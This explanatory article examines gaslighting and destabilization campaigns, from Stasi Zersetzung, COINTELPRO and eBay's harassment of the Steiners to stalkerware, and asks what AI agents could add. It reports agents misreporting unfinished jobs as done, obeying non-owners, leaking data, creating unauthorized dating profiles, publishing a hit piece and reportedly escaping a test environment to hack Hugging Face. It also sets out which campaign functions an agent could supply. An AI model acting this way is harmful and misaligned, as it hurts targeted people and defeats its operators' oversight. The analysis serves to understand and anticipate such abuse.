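# Targeted psychological destabilization of individuals by autonomous AI agents

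## What a destabilization campaign is and what an AI agent adds

A destabilization campaign is a sustained, usually hidden series of acts meant to damage one person's confidence, relationships or standing. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran such campaigns against dissidents, and some abusive partners do much the same at home. The work used to be slow because somebody had to study the target, write the letters, keep the lies consistent and continue for months. AI agents could now do much of this work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a browser or a phone line, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

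The operator is the person or body that sets up an agent and holds the account it runs on. The provider is the company that hosts the model the agent calls. An operator doesn't need a provider if they run an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own computers. American courts have begun to address who is acting when an agent acts. In August 2026 the technology blog Techdirt reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not the agent, but it is hard to determine which person.

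This invented example shows how a campaign might look to its target. A woman arrives at the dentist on Thursday, the day in her calendar, and learns that her appointment was on Tuesday. She apologises. A week later the same thing happens with a meeting at work. Then a friend turns cold after waiting alone for her in a restaurant for an hour. The woman has a message from the friend cancelling the dinner, but the friend never wrote it and has no trace of it on their phone. In the fifth week her manager calls her in because a customer has complained, giving dates, that she seemed confused and smelled of drink. She doesn't drink. But she has missed two appointments and come close to accusing a friend of lying, and when the manager asks if everything is all right at home, she admits that she has been forgetting things.

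Everyone she speaks to in this story, including the receptionist, the friend and the manager, honestly tells her what they know, and these reports cause most of the harm.

### Gaslighting

Gaslighting is manipulation that leads a person to distrust their own memory, perception or judgement. The word comes from George Cukor's 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband dims and brightens the lamps and insists that his wife is imagining it. The sociologist Paige Sweet defined it in *The Sociology of Gaslighting* (2019) as a set of attempts to build a "surreal" social environment in which an intimate partner comes to "seem or feel" crazy. Seeming crazy can harm a person even if she feels sane, because her employer may let her go.

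Sweet interviewed 43 women from domestic violence support groups in and around Chicago. All 43 described some gaslighting, and all but three said their abusers called them crazy. Because the women came from support groups, the interviews cannot show how common gaslighting is. For a rough idea, Sweet cites a 2014 survey of 2,500 callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, who are not a random sample either. In that survey, 73.8% said a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their mind.

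Most of the tactics in the interviews were small. One man took his wife's keys and told her she had lost them "again". Another lied about the colour of the shirt he had worn the day before. The case closest to the invented one above is that of a woman Sweet calls Simone. During their divorce, her ex-husband, working alone and by hand, broke into her social media accounts and published posts that made her look unstable. He also got into her bank accounts and moved her money around at random. Then, in front of friends and family, he pointed to the results as proof that she could not be trusted with the children. Simone felt she could no longer tell what was real.

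Sweet argues that such acts wreck lives only when the abuser can exploit an existing inequality, such as the old idea that women are irrational or police who no longer believe the caller. Undocumented women in her study heard invented stories about immigration patrols in the neighbourhood and stayed indoors, because real patrols would have endangered them.

Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz proposed a more psychological mechanism in 2025. According to McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), they treat gaslighting as a kind of learning. People constantly predict what will happen next and adjust when a prediction fails, a process psychologists call prediction error minimization. A gaslighter who is close to the target behaves unexpectedly. When the target looks for an explanation, the gaslighter suggests that the target's grip on reality is poor.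 After enough repetitions, the target comes to believe that they are what Klein calls "epistemically incompetent", meaning bad at knowing things. An earlier study by Klein, Li and Wood, *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships*, draws on written accounts from 65 people who said they had been gaslighted. The 2025 model is still a theory, and Klein wants further research to validate its components.

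Klein thinks gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, while Sweet thinks it does far more harm to someone whom institutions already disbelieve. Both think the gaslighter needs a bond with the target, and this matters more for the case of an agent than their disagreement does. A stranger's remark that you are losing your mind has little effect. An agent working for a stranger would therefore have to exploit trust the target already has, either by impersonating someone the target knows or by altering records the target relies on, such as a calendar or a bank balance. It is an open question whether tampering with records can cause as much self-doubt as gaslighting by a husband.

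Borrowed trust does help the attacker by letting someone else supply the explanation that the fault lies with the target. In Klein's model the gaslighter has to do this, but in the invented case the friend does it sincerely, by denying a message she didn't send. Sweet found something similar in her interviews, where police and court officials who accepted the abuser's version became "unknowing colluders".

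A destabilization campaign can do harm even if it never makes the target doubt herself, for example by persuading her manager to doubt her. *Workplace gaslighting* (Popat and Pandey, 2026), a review of 58 articles, concludes that gaslighting behaviour should be distinguished from the experience of being gaslit, since some targets never come to doubt themselves.

### Why a second opinion matters

Philosophers describe the target's position as a dilemma. She can trust the gaslighter and conclude that her own judgement is bad. Or she can reject his word and live with the consequences of deciding that he is unreliable or even malicious (Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*). Both choices are painful, and while only two people are involved, she has no easy way to decide between them.

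A third person changes that. If a neighbour also saw the lamps go dim, the target can attribute the surprise to something other than her own incompetence. The gaslighter therefore has good reason to keep the neighbour away. A woman Sweet calls Fabiola had moved to the United States to be with her boyfriend, who told her that she had nobody else there. Sweet thinks his version of events was stronger because no one was around to offer another. A second woman, Liz, stayed with a husband who pretended to have cancer, invented appointments and faked the effects of chemotherapy. She was undocumented and feared that the healthcare system would be used to track her, which left her too isolated to discover the deception. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, treats cutting a person off from their community as a gaslighting strategy in itself, and points out that third parties can steady a victim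 or help to unsettle them.

Gaslighting also overlaps with coercive control, the wider pattern of monitoring, isolation and intimidation by which one person dominates another. The boyfriend of one of Sweet's interviewees followed her, read her texts, rang her friends to check up on her and cut the phone line. Most researchers don't treat the two terms as synonyms. In the studies covered by *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, 30 explained gaslighting as manipulation and only 5 as control or coercive control. Abusers can use digital tools for both, without living with the victim. VISION's *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?* describes technology-facilitated abuse as intensifying coercive control between partners but also coming from strangers.

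Asking someone else only helps if that person is honest. *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a woman in Southampton who began receiving AI-generated intimate images of herself from two Instagram accounts in May 2026. The sender mentioned private details that pointed to her abusive former partner. Someone later left a parcel at the end of her road, at the point where a restraining order required him to stop. The stalker was a childhood friend who had made himself the person she checked her fears with, and who comforted her when she did. He ran the campaign himself and used AI only for the images. In October 2026 a court sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

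### Where the edges are

Ordinary harassment is mostly open. Popat and Pandey distinguish workplace bullies, who are usually direct and confrontational, from gaslighters, who keep up appearances and may even seem concerned. Real cases blur this distinction. In sentencing remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), the judge described how, from September 2023, a woman had sent abuse and lies about a former partner to his employers, his colleagues, solicitors, politicians, a foreign ambassador, news organisations and his brother. The case also involved a fake Twitter account. The volume of abuse looks like harassment, but the choice of recipients looks like an attempt to destroy his reputation.

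A fraudster wants money, and the victim's confusion is a means or a by-product. One of Sweet's interviewees had a partner who stole her cash and then told her she was careless and had lost it. That lie is gaslighting, and if he did this often enough, the lie might harm her more than the theft.

Propaganda targets a population, while a destabilization campaign targets a particular person. Some scholars use the word "gaslighting" for the treatment of whole populations too. One paper that Popat and Pandey reviewed applies it to government policy on climate resilience in regional Australia, on the ground that the policy denies what residents have lived through. A resident might well feel gaslit by the policy, but it isn't a destabilization campaign, because no official picked her out, studied her friends and wrote to her employer.

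Accidental harm by a chatbot is the hardest case to classify. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT helped weaken her hold on reality without anyone intending it. Several theorists, including Kirk-Giannini, discuss accounts on which gaslighting requires no particular intention, so this might count as gaslighting, but it is not a campaign because a campaign has an aim. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in a report on violence against women and girls, distinguish abuse that a chatbot initiates from abuse that a chatbot helps a user commit. Agents do not fit neatly into either category, because an operator may set the goal and leave the agent to choose every step.

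### Five things a campaign needs

Whoever runs it, a campaign needs knowledge of the target, access to a channel, a false or hidden identity, consistency over time, and a way to keep the target from checking with others. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on how far agents can supply these. It describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to a group chat.

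People close to a target already have the knowledge they need. Simone's ex-husband had her old mental health records to use against her, and the Southampton stalker knew exactly where a restraining order took effect. A stranger had to do research, pay for it, or recruit informants. An agent can quickly read what is public about a person and write something tailored to them. This happened to the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh, who describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. Private information is harder to get, though an agent that handles someone's correspondence may leak it. In the Shapira study, several such agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people who were not their owners.

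Someone who wanted a channel to a target used to need to be in the house or know a password. AI agents start with such channels because they need them to be useful, and a single permission can reach many people. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that a North Carolina engineer gave an OpenClaw agent access to his text messages, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. That was a malfunction of his own agent on his own account. Using someone else's account without permission requires breaking in, but strong models can now break into systems. Techdirt recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI repository Hugging Face. A private person's mailbox is unlikely to be better defended than Hugging Face was.

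False identities have become the easiest part of a campaign to produce. The Southampton stalker used just two accounts, neither with a profile picture. An agent can create and run such accounts itself, and some have done so without being asked. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) records agents setting up dating profiles without users' knowledge, at least one of them with a real person's photographs. Amateurs can also imitate a particular person. FE Week's *Student stalked staff and talked to their AI ‘deep fakes’* (2026) reports that a 19-year-old who stalked two staff members at an English college used AI software to make virtual versions of them. He made them to talk to, not to fool anyone, but software that can imitate how someone talks could also be used to deceive other people.

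People struggle to keep a campaign consistent because they forget which account said what, have jobs, and lose their tempers. OpenClaw agents run around the clock, keep memory files between sessions, and can act on a schedule, which in theory suits them to a sustained campaign. In practice, Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks often failed to run and that the agents kept returning to their owners for instructions, even when told to act on their own. People initiated most of what the agents did, and some agents reported jobs as finished when they were not. The study used the models of February 2026, and agents have become much more dependable since, so its findings are better read as a lower bound on what agents can do.

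An agent is worst placed to perform the function of keeping the target from checking. It can't hide a phone, cut a wire, or stop a woman from comparing phones with a friend in person. But it could contact the people she would turn to before she does. A complaint to her employer or a worrying note to her sister would make them doubt her when she asked for help. An agent could also pose as a sympathetic stranger online, though it would struggle to match the Southampton stalker, who had known his victim since she was 16.

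### The state of the evidence

On 14 November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. A search of news coverage up to early December found no confirmed case in which an agent ran a destabilization campaign against a person from start to finish. General registers do record single events. The AI Incident Database lists the attack on Shambaugh under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and the OECD's register includes the dating profiles. But a campaign consists of many events, most of them too trivial to report, such as a moved appointment or a friend acting coldly.

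There may be no recorded case of an AI agent running a destabilization campaign because none has happened. The Shapira study suggests that an agent in early 2026 would have needed so much help that using one would have saved its operator little work. This explanation becomes weaker as agents improve. Another possibility is that such campaigns are hard to detect. In the Southampton case, when the woman first went to the police, they believed the messages came from an IP address outside the UK. The stalker was identified by DNA from a parcel he had left by her road, and a campaign run by an agent would not leave that kind of physical evidence.

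## Campaigns against individuals by the Stasi, the FBI and eBay

People have run destabilization campaigns by hand for decades, and a few left good records. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left the most, because it planned in writing and many of its files outlived the state. A Senate inquiry documented the FBI's campaigns against American activists, and a criminal case documented a short campaign by eBay's security staff. These records help show what AI agents would change. If such campaigns were rare mainly because they took so much work, agents should make them common by doing that work, but they would help much less if the campaigns depended on somebody the target trusted.

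### Zersetzung and Directive 1/76

*Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", was the Stasi's method of breaking opponents without arresting them. The word came from military language. Under the Nazis, people who doubted the final victory risked prosecution for "decomposing" the strength of the armed forces. The Stasi rarely used the method in its first decades and locked people up instead, according to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a history from the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship. Arrests became awkward in the 1970s. East Germany signed a treaty with West Germany in 1972, joined the United Nations and officially committed itself to human rights. Foreign embassies and press offices opened in East Berlin, and the regime wanted to look respectable to them.

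In 1976 Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, issued Directive 1/76, which set the rules for "operational cases", the Stasi's investigations of suspected opponents. Section 2.6 dealt with Zersetzung, which aimed to split, paralyse, disorganise and isolate "hostile-negative forces". Officers were to use it when they had evidence of a crime but a trial would be politically damaging. They could also use it alongside a prosecution or as prevention. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, describes Zersetzung as a substitute for prosecution, since it could close a case on its own.

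Against individuals, the directive recommends ruining their reputations by mixing true, discrediting claims that are easy to check with false ones that are believable but impossible to refute. A colleague who confirms the true claims may then believe the false ones. The target can't prove, for example, that she never had an affair. The directive also recommends systematically organising failures in people's work and social lives to undermine their self-confidence. This is close to Klein's model of gaslighting, in which somebody arranges bad surprises and the target learns to blame herself for them.

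An operational case usually began with a hint that somebody had broken East German law, which could mean no more than writing a leaflet. Officers then collected information on the suspect and the suspect's family, friends and colleagues. They could open letters, tap the phone and search the flat in secret. Before any Zersetzung began, they had to write a detailed plan and get the head of their department or district office to approve it. Plans against groups or prominent people went to Mielke or one of his deputies.

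This work was slow. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which holds the files, has published a selection for schools from a case called "Bekenntnis". The opening report dates from June 1984, and the plan to decompose the group involved followed more than sixteen months later, in October 1985. In theory, officers couldn't save time by reusing an old plan. Pechmann (1986), a Stasi officer's thesis, warns that there is no recipe for Zersetzung because each measure depends on the material, the situation and the individual target.

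### Informers and staged failures

Stasi officers rarely approached a target themselves, relying instead on unofficial collaborators, ordinary citizens who secretly informed for them. Mielke (1976), in *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"*, ordered the heads of units to work out which informers they had, what each could do, and where they needed to recruit more. Employers, teachers and the regular police also carried out some of the measures, according to *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression*.

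The Stasi could stall a career or block an application by influencing employers and public offices. LAkD thinks people could recognise this as punishment fairly easily. Trouble at home was harder to explain. The Stasi sometimes sent an informer to tempt a husband or wife into an affair, and sometimes a few faked phone calls or letters were enough to make a couple distrust each other.

Stasi officers who secretly searched a flat normally took care to leave no trace, but during Zersetzung they sometimes left one on purpose. LAkD describes a woman who kept her flat very tidy and repeatedly found something in it conspicuously changed. She could think of no rational explanation, and it drove her mad. Of the cases in these accounts, hers is the closest to *Gaslight*, in which a husband dims the lamps. It is harder to check than the others here because LAkD gives no name or file number for her.

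In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several people from the circle of Siegfried Reiprich, a dissident in Jena. To cast suspicion on him, it left him free and didn't even summon him for questioning. Interrogators told or hinted to the prisoners that he had given evidence against them. The state later deported the prisoners to the West without trial, and some of them discussed their suspicion of him in public there. They were sincere, and the fact that he had stayed free gave them a reason to suspect him. The suspicion disappeared completely only after the Stasi's files opened.

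### The pastor in Pankow

The files on a church peace group in Pankow, a district of Berlin, show how officers combined these methods against one person, a pastor and active member of the group whose name the archive has removed. The group first met on 24 October 1981. Its membership soon grew from about 15 to between 35 and 40, and in May 1983 it drew 350 people to a public event. These figures come from Stasi-Mediathek's *Abschlußbericht zum OV "Virus"*, the Stasi's closing report on the case, and the Stasi had some interest in making the group look dangerous. It had opened the case, code-named "Virus", in September 1982 against two people who led the group and were suspected of four offences, including anti-state agitation.

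The group needed the parish's consent to work, which made the pastor a useful target. Her colleagues in the peace movement might have overlooked a scandal, but the older members of the congregation probably would not have.

The Stasi-Mediathek holds the officers' plan of 9 August 1983, *Plan zur Zersetzung zum OV "Virus"*. It reads like ordinary office paperwork, with an officer and a deadline listed beside each task. The typed aim was to make a married couple "harmless", which someone changed by hand to "ineffective".

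Much of the effort went into the group's public meetings. The officers wanted 25 to 30 of the Stasi's own full-time students, in six teams of five, to attend from September and argue the government's side. The students would attend an introductory session, their team leaders would be briefed before every outing, and the students would write a report afterwards. According to LAkD, the Stasi mainly wanted to make the evenings unattractive to people who had come for an open discussion, so the students didn't have to win the arguments.

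The measures against the pastor were more intimate. An informer code-named "Horst Hoffmann" was to bring up her supposed affair in a confidential talk, "man to man". The officers believed that trust between her and her husband was already damaged, and they wanted to damage it further. Another informer was to pose as a Jehovah's Witness and visit selected, mostly elderly parishioners. He would preach a little, denounce the pastor as an adulteress and show photographs of the peace group's supposedly loose life. The officers hoped that these parishioners would then ask the church superintendent for an explanation. The superintendent would then have heard the story from worried churchgoers, with no sign that the Stasi was involved.

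According to LAkD, the Stasi then circulated photomontages in the parish and the peace group that showed the pastor's partner as a deceived husband. The photomontages unsettled people in the parish. After four weeks, the pastor reported the matter to the police.

Her complaint to the police made things much worse. The Stasi told the police to summon her friends, her relatives and even strangers for questioning, and every interview spread the rumour to somebody new. As the questioning went on, more people came to believe that the rumour must have some truth to it. She tried to withdraw her complaint, but the police refused to let her. They dropped the investigation months later without a result.

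The Stasi closed the case in May 1988, after more than five and a half years. By its own standards the campaign had worked, because the group had almost stopped meeting. But in autumn 1989, when the regime was collapsing, the group's most active members turned up in other opposition movements.

### How many victims, and what happened to them

Nobody knows how many people the Stasi treated this way. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting harm. LAkD repeats the figure without explaining how the commissioner reached it and says the total is hard to establish in retrospect.

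Surveys give far larger numbers. *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression* (Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which around 10% of former East Germans reported "soft" repression, meaning covert pressure such as surveillance, rumours and harassment at work. *The long arm of repression* puts the share personally affected by any kind of repression at 15%, with a further 29% affected indirectly. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, so even 10% would be well over a million people. The surveys and the commissioner count different things. A man whom the Stasi interrogated twice would count in the surveys even if he suffered no lasting harm and nobody wrote a Zersetzung plan for him. The surveys also depend on people knowing what the Stasi did to them, and Zersetzung was supposed to keep them from knowing.

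The clinical evidence is better, though the samples are small. In a 1994 study that Marheinecke and colleagues summarise, victims reported restlessness, poor sleep and heavy sweating, and had high rates of recurrent depression, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder. Later research found that the damage can last for decades and be almost as severe as in former political prisoners.

Marheinecke's team recruited 100 former East Germans aged 50 to 78, mostly from Thuringia and Saxony. Forty-nine had experienced at least two forms of soft repression, and 51 reported none. The researchers matched the groups for age, sex and region, and excluded former political prisoners. More than thirty years after the repression, the affected group had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma. They also had higher levels of one of the two blood markers of inflammation that the team measured.

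The team then gave participants a standard stress test, a mock job interview followed by mental arithmetic in front of two expressionless observers. The affected group felt more stressed overall, but the stress hormone cortisol rose clearly in 72% of them and 65% of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. Heart rates didn't differ either, though the team had to discard about 40% of those recordings.

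The results don't show that the victims' stress systems had recovered, because the people in the worst condition mostly didn't take the test. Twenty of the 49 affected people missed it, compared with 4 of the 51 controls. Some were physically ill, and others declined because they felt too unstable or had personal reasons. Those twenty had far more anxiety, depression and trauma symptoms than the affected people who took part. The researchers had also turned away 12 affected volunteers and one control at the first interview because of their mental health. Early on, they had to move the test to another room because the bare, dark basement reminded several participants of Stasi interrogations.

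The twenty who missed the test had reported about as much repression as the others, so the amount of repression doesn't explain why they were so much worse off. Marheinecke and colleagues suggest that how people understood the repression may matter. An activist could expect trouble from the state and see it as part of a struggle, while someone the Stasi targeted for no apparent reason might more easily feel self-doubt and shame. The team hasn't tested this, but it fits what researchers on gaslighting say. If this is right, a hidden campaign would do the most harm to private individuals with no known enemies.

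### Did the Stasi run short of labour or of access?

Zersetzung took a lot of work. The Virus plan called for some thirty people to deal with a group of about forty. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the head department responsible for churches, culture and the opposition had 461 staff in autumn 1989 and was working on 31 operational cases and 59 smaller checks on individuals. That is about five staff per case or check, though the department also had plenty of other work. The Stasi pursued the dissidents Gerd and Ulrike Poppe in one operation from 1976 to 1989, and its records on them fill 30 volumes, according to dissidenten.eu's *Gerd Poppe*.

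But most of the thirty people in the Virus plan were students whose job was to attend meetings. The approaches to the couple and to the elderly parishioners needed two informers and somebody to direct them. These approaches required a man who could plausibly have a private talk about a marriage, and such a man is hard to find even with a bigger budget.

Informers whom the targets trusted were scarce even for the Stasi. It had about 189,000 informers in 1989, one for every 89 East Germans, but only some 3,900 of them, about 2%, belonged to the category that had direct contact with supposed enemies and had their trust, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. The Stasi never thoroughly infiltrated the churches, where much of the opposition met. It also had to protect the trusted informers it had. Pechmann tells officers to check whether a measure would put an informer at risk before they use it. If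 a husband hears a damaging story from only one friend and it turns out to be false, he knows whom to suspect.

The Stasi used no insider in its campaign against Wolfgang Templin, another dissident. For weeks, strangers came to his door urgently wanting to buy or sell something. Each had placed a small ad and received a card, apparently from Templin, with the best offer. Goods were scarce, so the visitors were often furious to learn that he had made no offer. An AI agent could copy this more easily than any other Stasi operation, since it required only false messages in one man's name.

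The operation failed. Templin asked the visitors for their cards and kept them. As the pile grew, he could calm new visitors more easily, because the other cards showed them that something was wrong. Then freight companies announced deliveries of live chicks, and detectives came to ask about the scale of his business. Templin went public, the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a report, and the Stasi called the operation off. Each new card had annoyed him but also given him more evidence. The pastor had no such evidence, because people spread the story about her in conversations she didn't hear.

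So the claim that labour was the main limit is about half right. With more officers, the Stasi could have run more campaigns, probably ones like that against Templin. But the quieter campaigns depended on people already close to the target. An AI agent that could convincingly impersonate such a person would also remove part of this second limit, but only if it had access to the right account and the target didn't check in person.

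Unlike Templin, most targets could find out what the Stasi had done to them only after citizens occupied its offices in the winter of 1989–90. A law gave people the right to read their own files from 1992, but the files have gaps. The Zersetzung plan against the chemist Robert Havemann is missing several passages, which the Stasi may have destroyed, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

### The FBI's letter to Martin Luther King

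Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran similar operations under the name COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Its targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the student left. A Senate committee led by Frank Church counted more than 2,300 approved actions in its final report of 1976. Agents spread false word that members of a group were informers, as the Stasi did with Reiprich. In St. Louis the FBI sent an anonymous letter, signed "A Soul Sister", to the husband of a white woman who was active in a civil rights group. The letter hinted that she was sleeping with other men in the group. The couple later separated, and the local FBI office claimed some of the credit.

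The best-known letter went to Martin Luther King. In November 1964, William Sullivan, the head of the FBI's domestic intelligence division, had an agent fly to Miami and post a package containing an unsigned letter and a tape from microphones that agents had hidden in King's hotel rooms. The writer posed as a black American disgusted by King's private life, told him that there was "only one thing left for you to do", and gave him 34 days to do it. King's wife opened the package in January. King and his advisers took the letter as a demand that he kill himself. Sullivan told the committee that the tape was meant to break up the marriage.

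One man posted the package, but teams of agents had spent many months making the recordings behind it. The FBI therefore had enough labour and private information, but it had nobody whom King would believe. King soon concluded that the tape came from the FBI, since hardly anyone else in the country could have made it. He continued to campaign, and in March he was leading marches in Selma.

Fear of exposure probably restrained the FBI more than cost did. Local offices had to send their proposals to headquarters, where officials checked them for anything that might embarrass the Bureau. This worked until March 1971, when burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed stolen documents to newspapers and politicians. One routing slip carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". The FBI ended the programs within weeks. Carl Stern, a reporter at NBC, then sued for documents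 that explained the word, and the Church Committee's inquiry followed, several years after King's death.

### eBay's security team

In August 2019 seven people from eBay's security staff set out to frighten Ina and David Steiner, a couple in Natick, Massachusetts. The Steiners published EcommerceBytes, an online newsletter that eBay's leadership considered hostile. Court papers quote a message from the chief executive to another executive about when to "take her down", meaning Ina Steiner. Prosecutors charged neither executive, and the chief executive has denied knowing about the harassment.

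James Baugh, eBay's senior director of safety and security, led the team. It sent the couple live cockroaches, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath and a book about surviving the death of a spouse. It also sent pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name to his neighbours' homes. Team members threatened the couple from fake Twitter accounts, published their address and posted online advertisements inviting strangers to the house for sex, much as the Stasi had sent strangers to Templin. The team also planned for one member to contact the Steiners openly as an eBay employee and offer to help them find the culprits.

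Seven people worked on eBay's campaign against the Steiners, a large team for two targets, and they included former police officers and professional analysts. None of them knew the Steiners or anyone close to them, so they could frighten the couple but could not make them doubt themselves. The deliveries were so plainly hostile that the Steiners knew from the start that somebody was after them.

Members of the team then flew to Massachusetts to follow the couple and planned to attach a tracker to their car. The Steiners noticed the surveillance and told the Natick police, who found that a team member had rented one of the cars. When the police contacted eBay for help, team members lied to them and to eBay's own lawyers and deleted messages, but the investigation continued. An AI agent could have placed the orders, run the accounts and written the advertisements without anyone travelling,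 so the Steiners would have had no rental car to spot outside their house. The police could still have found payments, account records and a provider's logs.

All seven pleaded guilty. Baugh received 57 months in prison, and David Harville, another of eBay's security directors, received 24. In January 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company itself with stalking, witness tampering and obstruction of justice, and agreed to defer prosecution. eBay admitted the facts, paid the maximum penalty of $3 million and accepted an outside compliance monitor for three years.

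## Stalkerware and abuse through accounts and home devices

The Stasi depended on informers whom its targets trusted, and it never had enough of them. An abusive partner starts with that trust, and often knows the target's phone passcode and pays the phone bill. Partner abuse therefore shows what a destabilization campaign looks like when the perpetrator already has access, and how much an AI agent could still add.

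### What the buyer of stalkerware sees

Stalkerware is software that secretly monitors someone's device for the person who installed it. It typically collects photos, messages, passwords and the phone's real-time location, according to This Week in Security, a reporter's newsletter. The software sends this data to the stalkerware company's servers, where the buyer can look through it.

The American product pcTattletale made a video every time the target used the device, and the buyer could log in to a website to watch it, according to a plea agreement quoted in CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. Such a video would show even messages that the target typed but did not send.

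### Ordinary apps that do the same job

Most people who spy on a partner can do it with ordinary apps instead of a product like pcTattletale. Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues showed this in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), the first detailed study of the market. They searched the web and the app stores automatically, then used machine learning to pick out several hundred apps that could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps, which have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child, and work just as well for spying on a partner. Some developers encouraged this use in their advertisements, blogs and customer support.

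The team also tested anti-virus and anti-spyware tools, and none of them flagged the dual-use apps as a threat. Better engineering would only partly fix this. The same app may be used to track a teenager who knows about it or a woman who doesn't, and a scanner can't detect whether the person being tracked has agreed to it. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware, still lists dual use among the ways stalkerware differs from other malicious software.

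*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to 15 languages and 27 countries and collected more than 51,000 apps from Google's store. Later papers give different counts of how many of these were dual-use. *Thwart Me If You Can* gives 854, while *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a study of parental control apps, gives 3,988.

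He can also get advice online. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied five online forums where people discussed how to monitor a partner, three of them devoted to suspected infidelity. Users described methods they had used and recommended them to others.

### Family plans and known passwords

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, asked 39 survivors of partner violence in New York, all of them women, how their abusers had used technology. They held 11 focus groups at centres where the city offers legal and social help, and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, case managers, lawyers and police officers. From about 1,000 pages of transcripts they identified 27 kinds of attack. They counted how many of the 89 participants mentioned something, but these counts don't measure how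 common it is, because one case manager may be describing many clients and another only one.

Twenty participants described abusers who had bought, and so owned, the devices their victims used, and 27 described abusers who controlled their victims' accounts, often through a shared family plan. One woman's phone company refused her request to take her number out of her husband's name. In at least ten cases, an abuser gave a phone to a child he shared with the victim, which let him find out what was going on in the other home after a separation. The mother might not be allowed to take the phone away, since he was legally entitled to contact the child.

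Abusers got passwords just as easily. Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared theirs as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Once it turned bad, some abusers used threats to demand new ones. Another 26 said that abusers could "hack" into accounts, but usually the abuser knew the victim well enough to guess. At least seven survivors said their abuser got into every new account they opened.

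Freed and colleagues call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who logs in with the right password and uses only the normal menus and buttons of the user interface (UI). Companies design their security mainly to keep strangers out, so it does little against this attacker.

Many of these abusers did more than watch their victims. One contacted every employer a woman had applied to, pretended to be her and sabotaged the meetings she had arranged. Others wrote to the victim's Facebook friends in her name to damage the friendships. Nine survivors said that the abuser had found and deleted their evidence of the abuse. One of them had kept a journal of her abuser's behaviour on her device. He told her the device needed an update, forced her to give him the password and erased the journal.

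Abusers also brought in other people. Twelve participants described third parties who joined in, often a new girlfriend who threatened the victim because she believed what the abuser had told her. Some abusers posted fake sex advertisements that gave the victim's address, and more than 25 people rang one woman's doorbell in one night. eBay's security team used the same kind of advertisement against the Steiners, but one person can place such an advertisement alone.

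### From secret knowledge to gaslighting

Fifteen participants in the New York study suspected spyware because the abuser knew details of private calls, texts or emails. The researchers heard of only three cases in which someone had confirmed spyware, for instance by taking the phone to a shop. Most of the women never learned how the abuser knew, and some described his knowledge as magic. A case manager whose clients said "he always seems to find me" looked into it and found that the phone's own tracking feature was on in about three cases. Specialist clinics now check devices for some victims.

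Surveillance like this frightens people, but it isn't gaslighting by itself, because a woman can trust her memory completely and still believe that her husband sees everything she does. It could become gaslighting if he denies watching her, or if she tells her sister that he listens to her calls but she can't explain how. Her sister may then mistake a true report for a sign of illness.

Home devices can produce effects closer to the dimming lamps in *Gaslight*. In June 2018 Nellie Bowles reported in *The New York Times* on people who had told helplines and shelters that they felt they were going crazy. One woman said her air conditioner had switched itself off, another that the code of her front-door lock changed every day, and a third that she kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Bowles described these calls as part of a wider pattern of abusers controlling household devices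 through phone apps. The Stasi officers who rearranged a tidy woman's flat had to get inside each time, whereas a man who set up the thermostat and still has the login can change it from another city after he has moved out.

Some remote control is too dramatic to cause self-doubt. The Boston radio station WBUR (2019) described an Australian woman whose former boyfriend had stalked her for months through apps linked to her Land Rover. He could allegedly control the windows and stop the car. A woman whose car stops by itself is unlikely to think she forgot something, though she might well believe that she had set the heating wrong.

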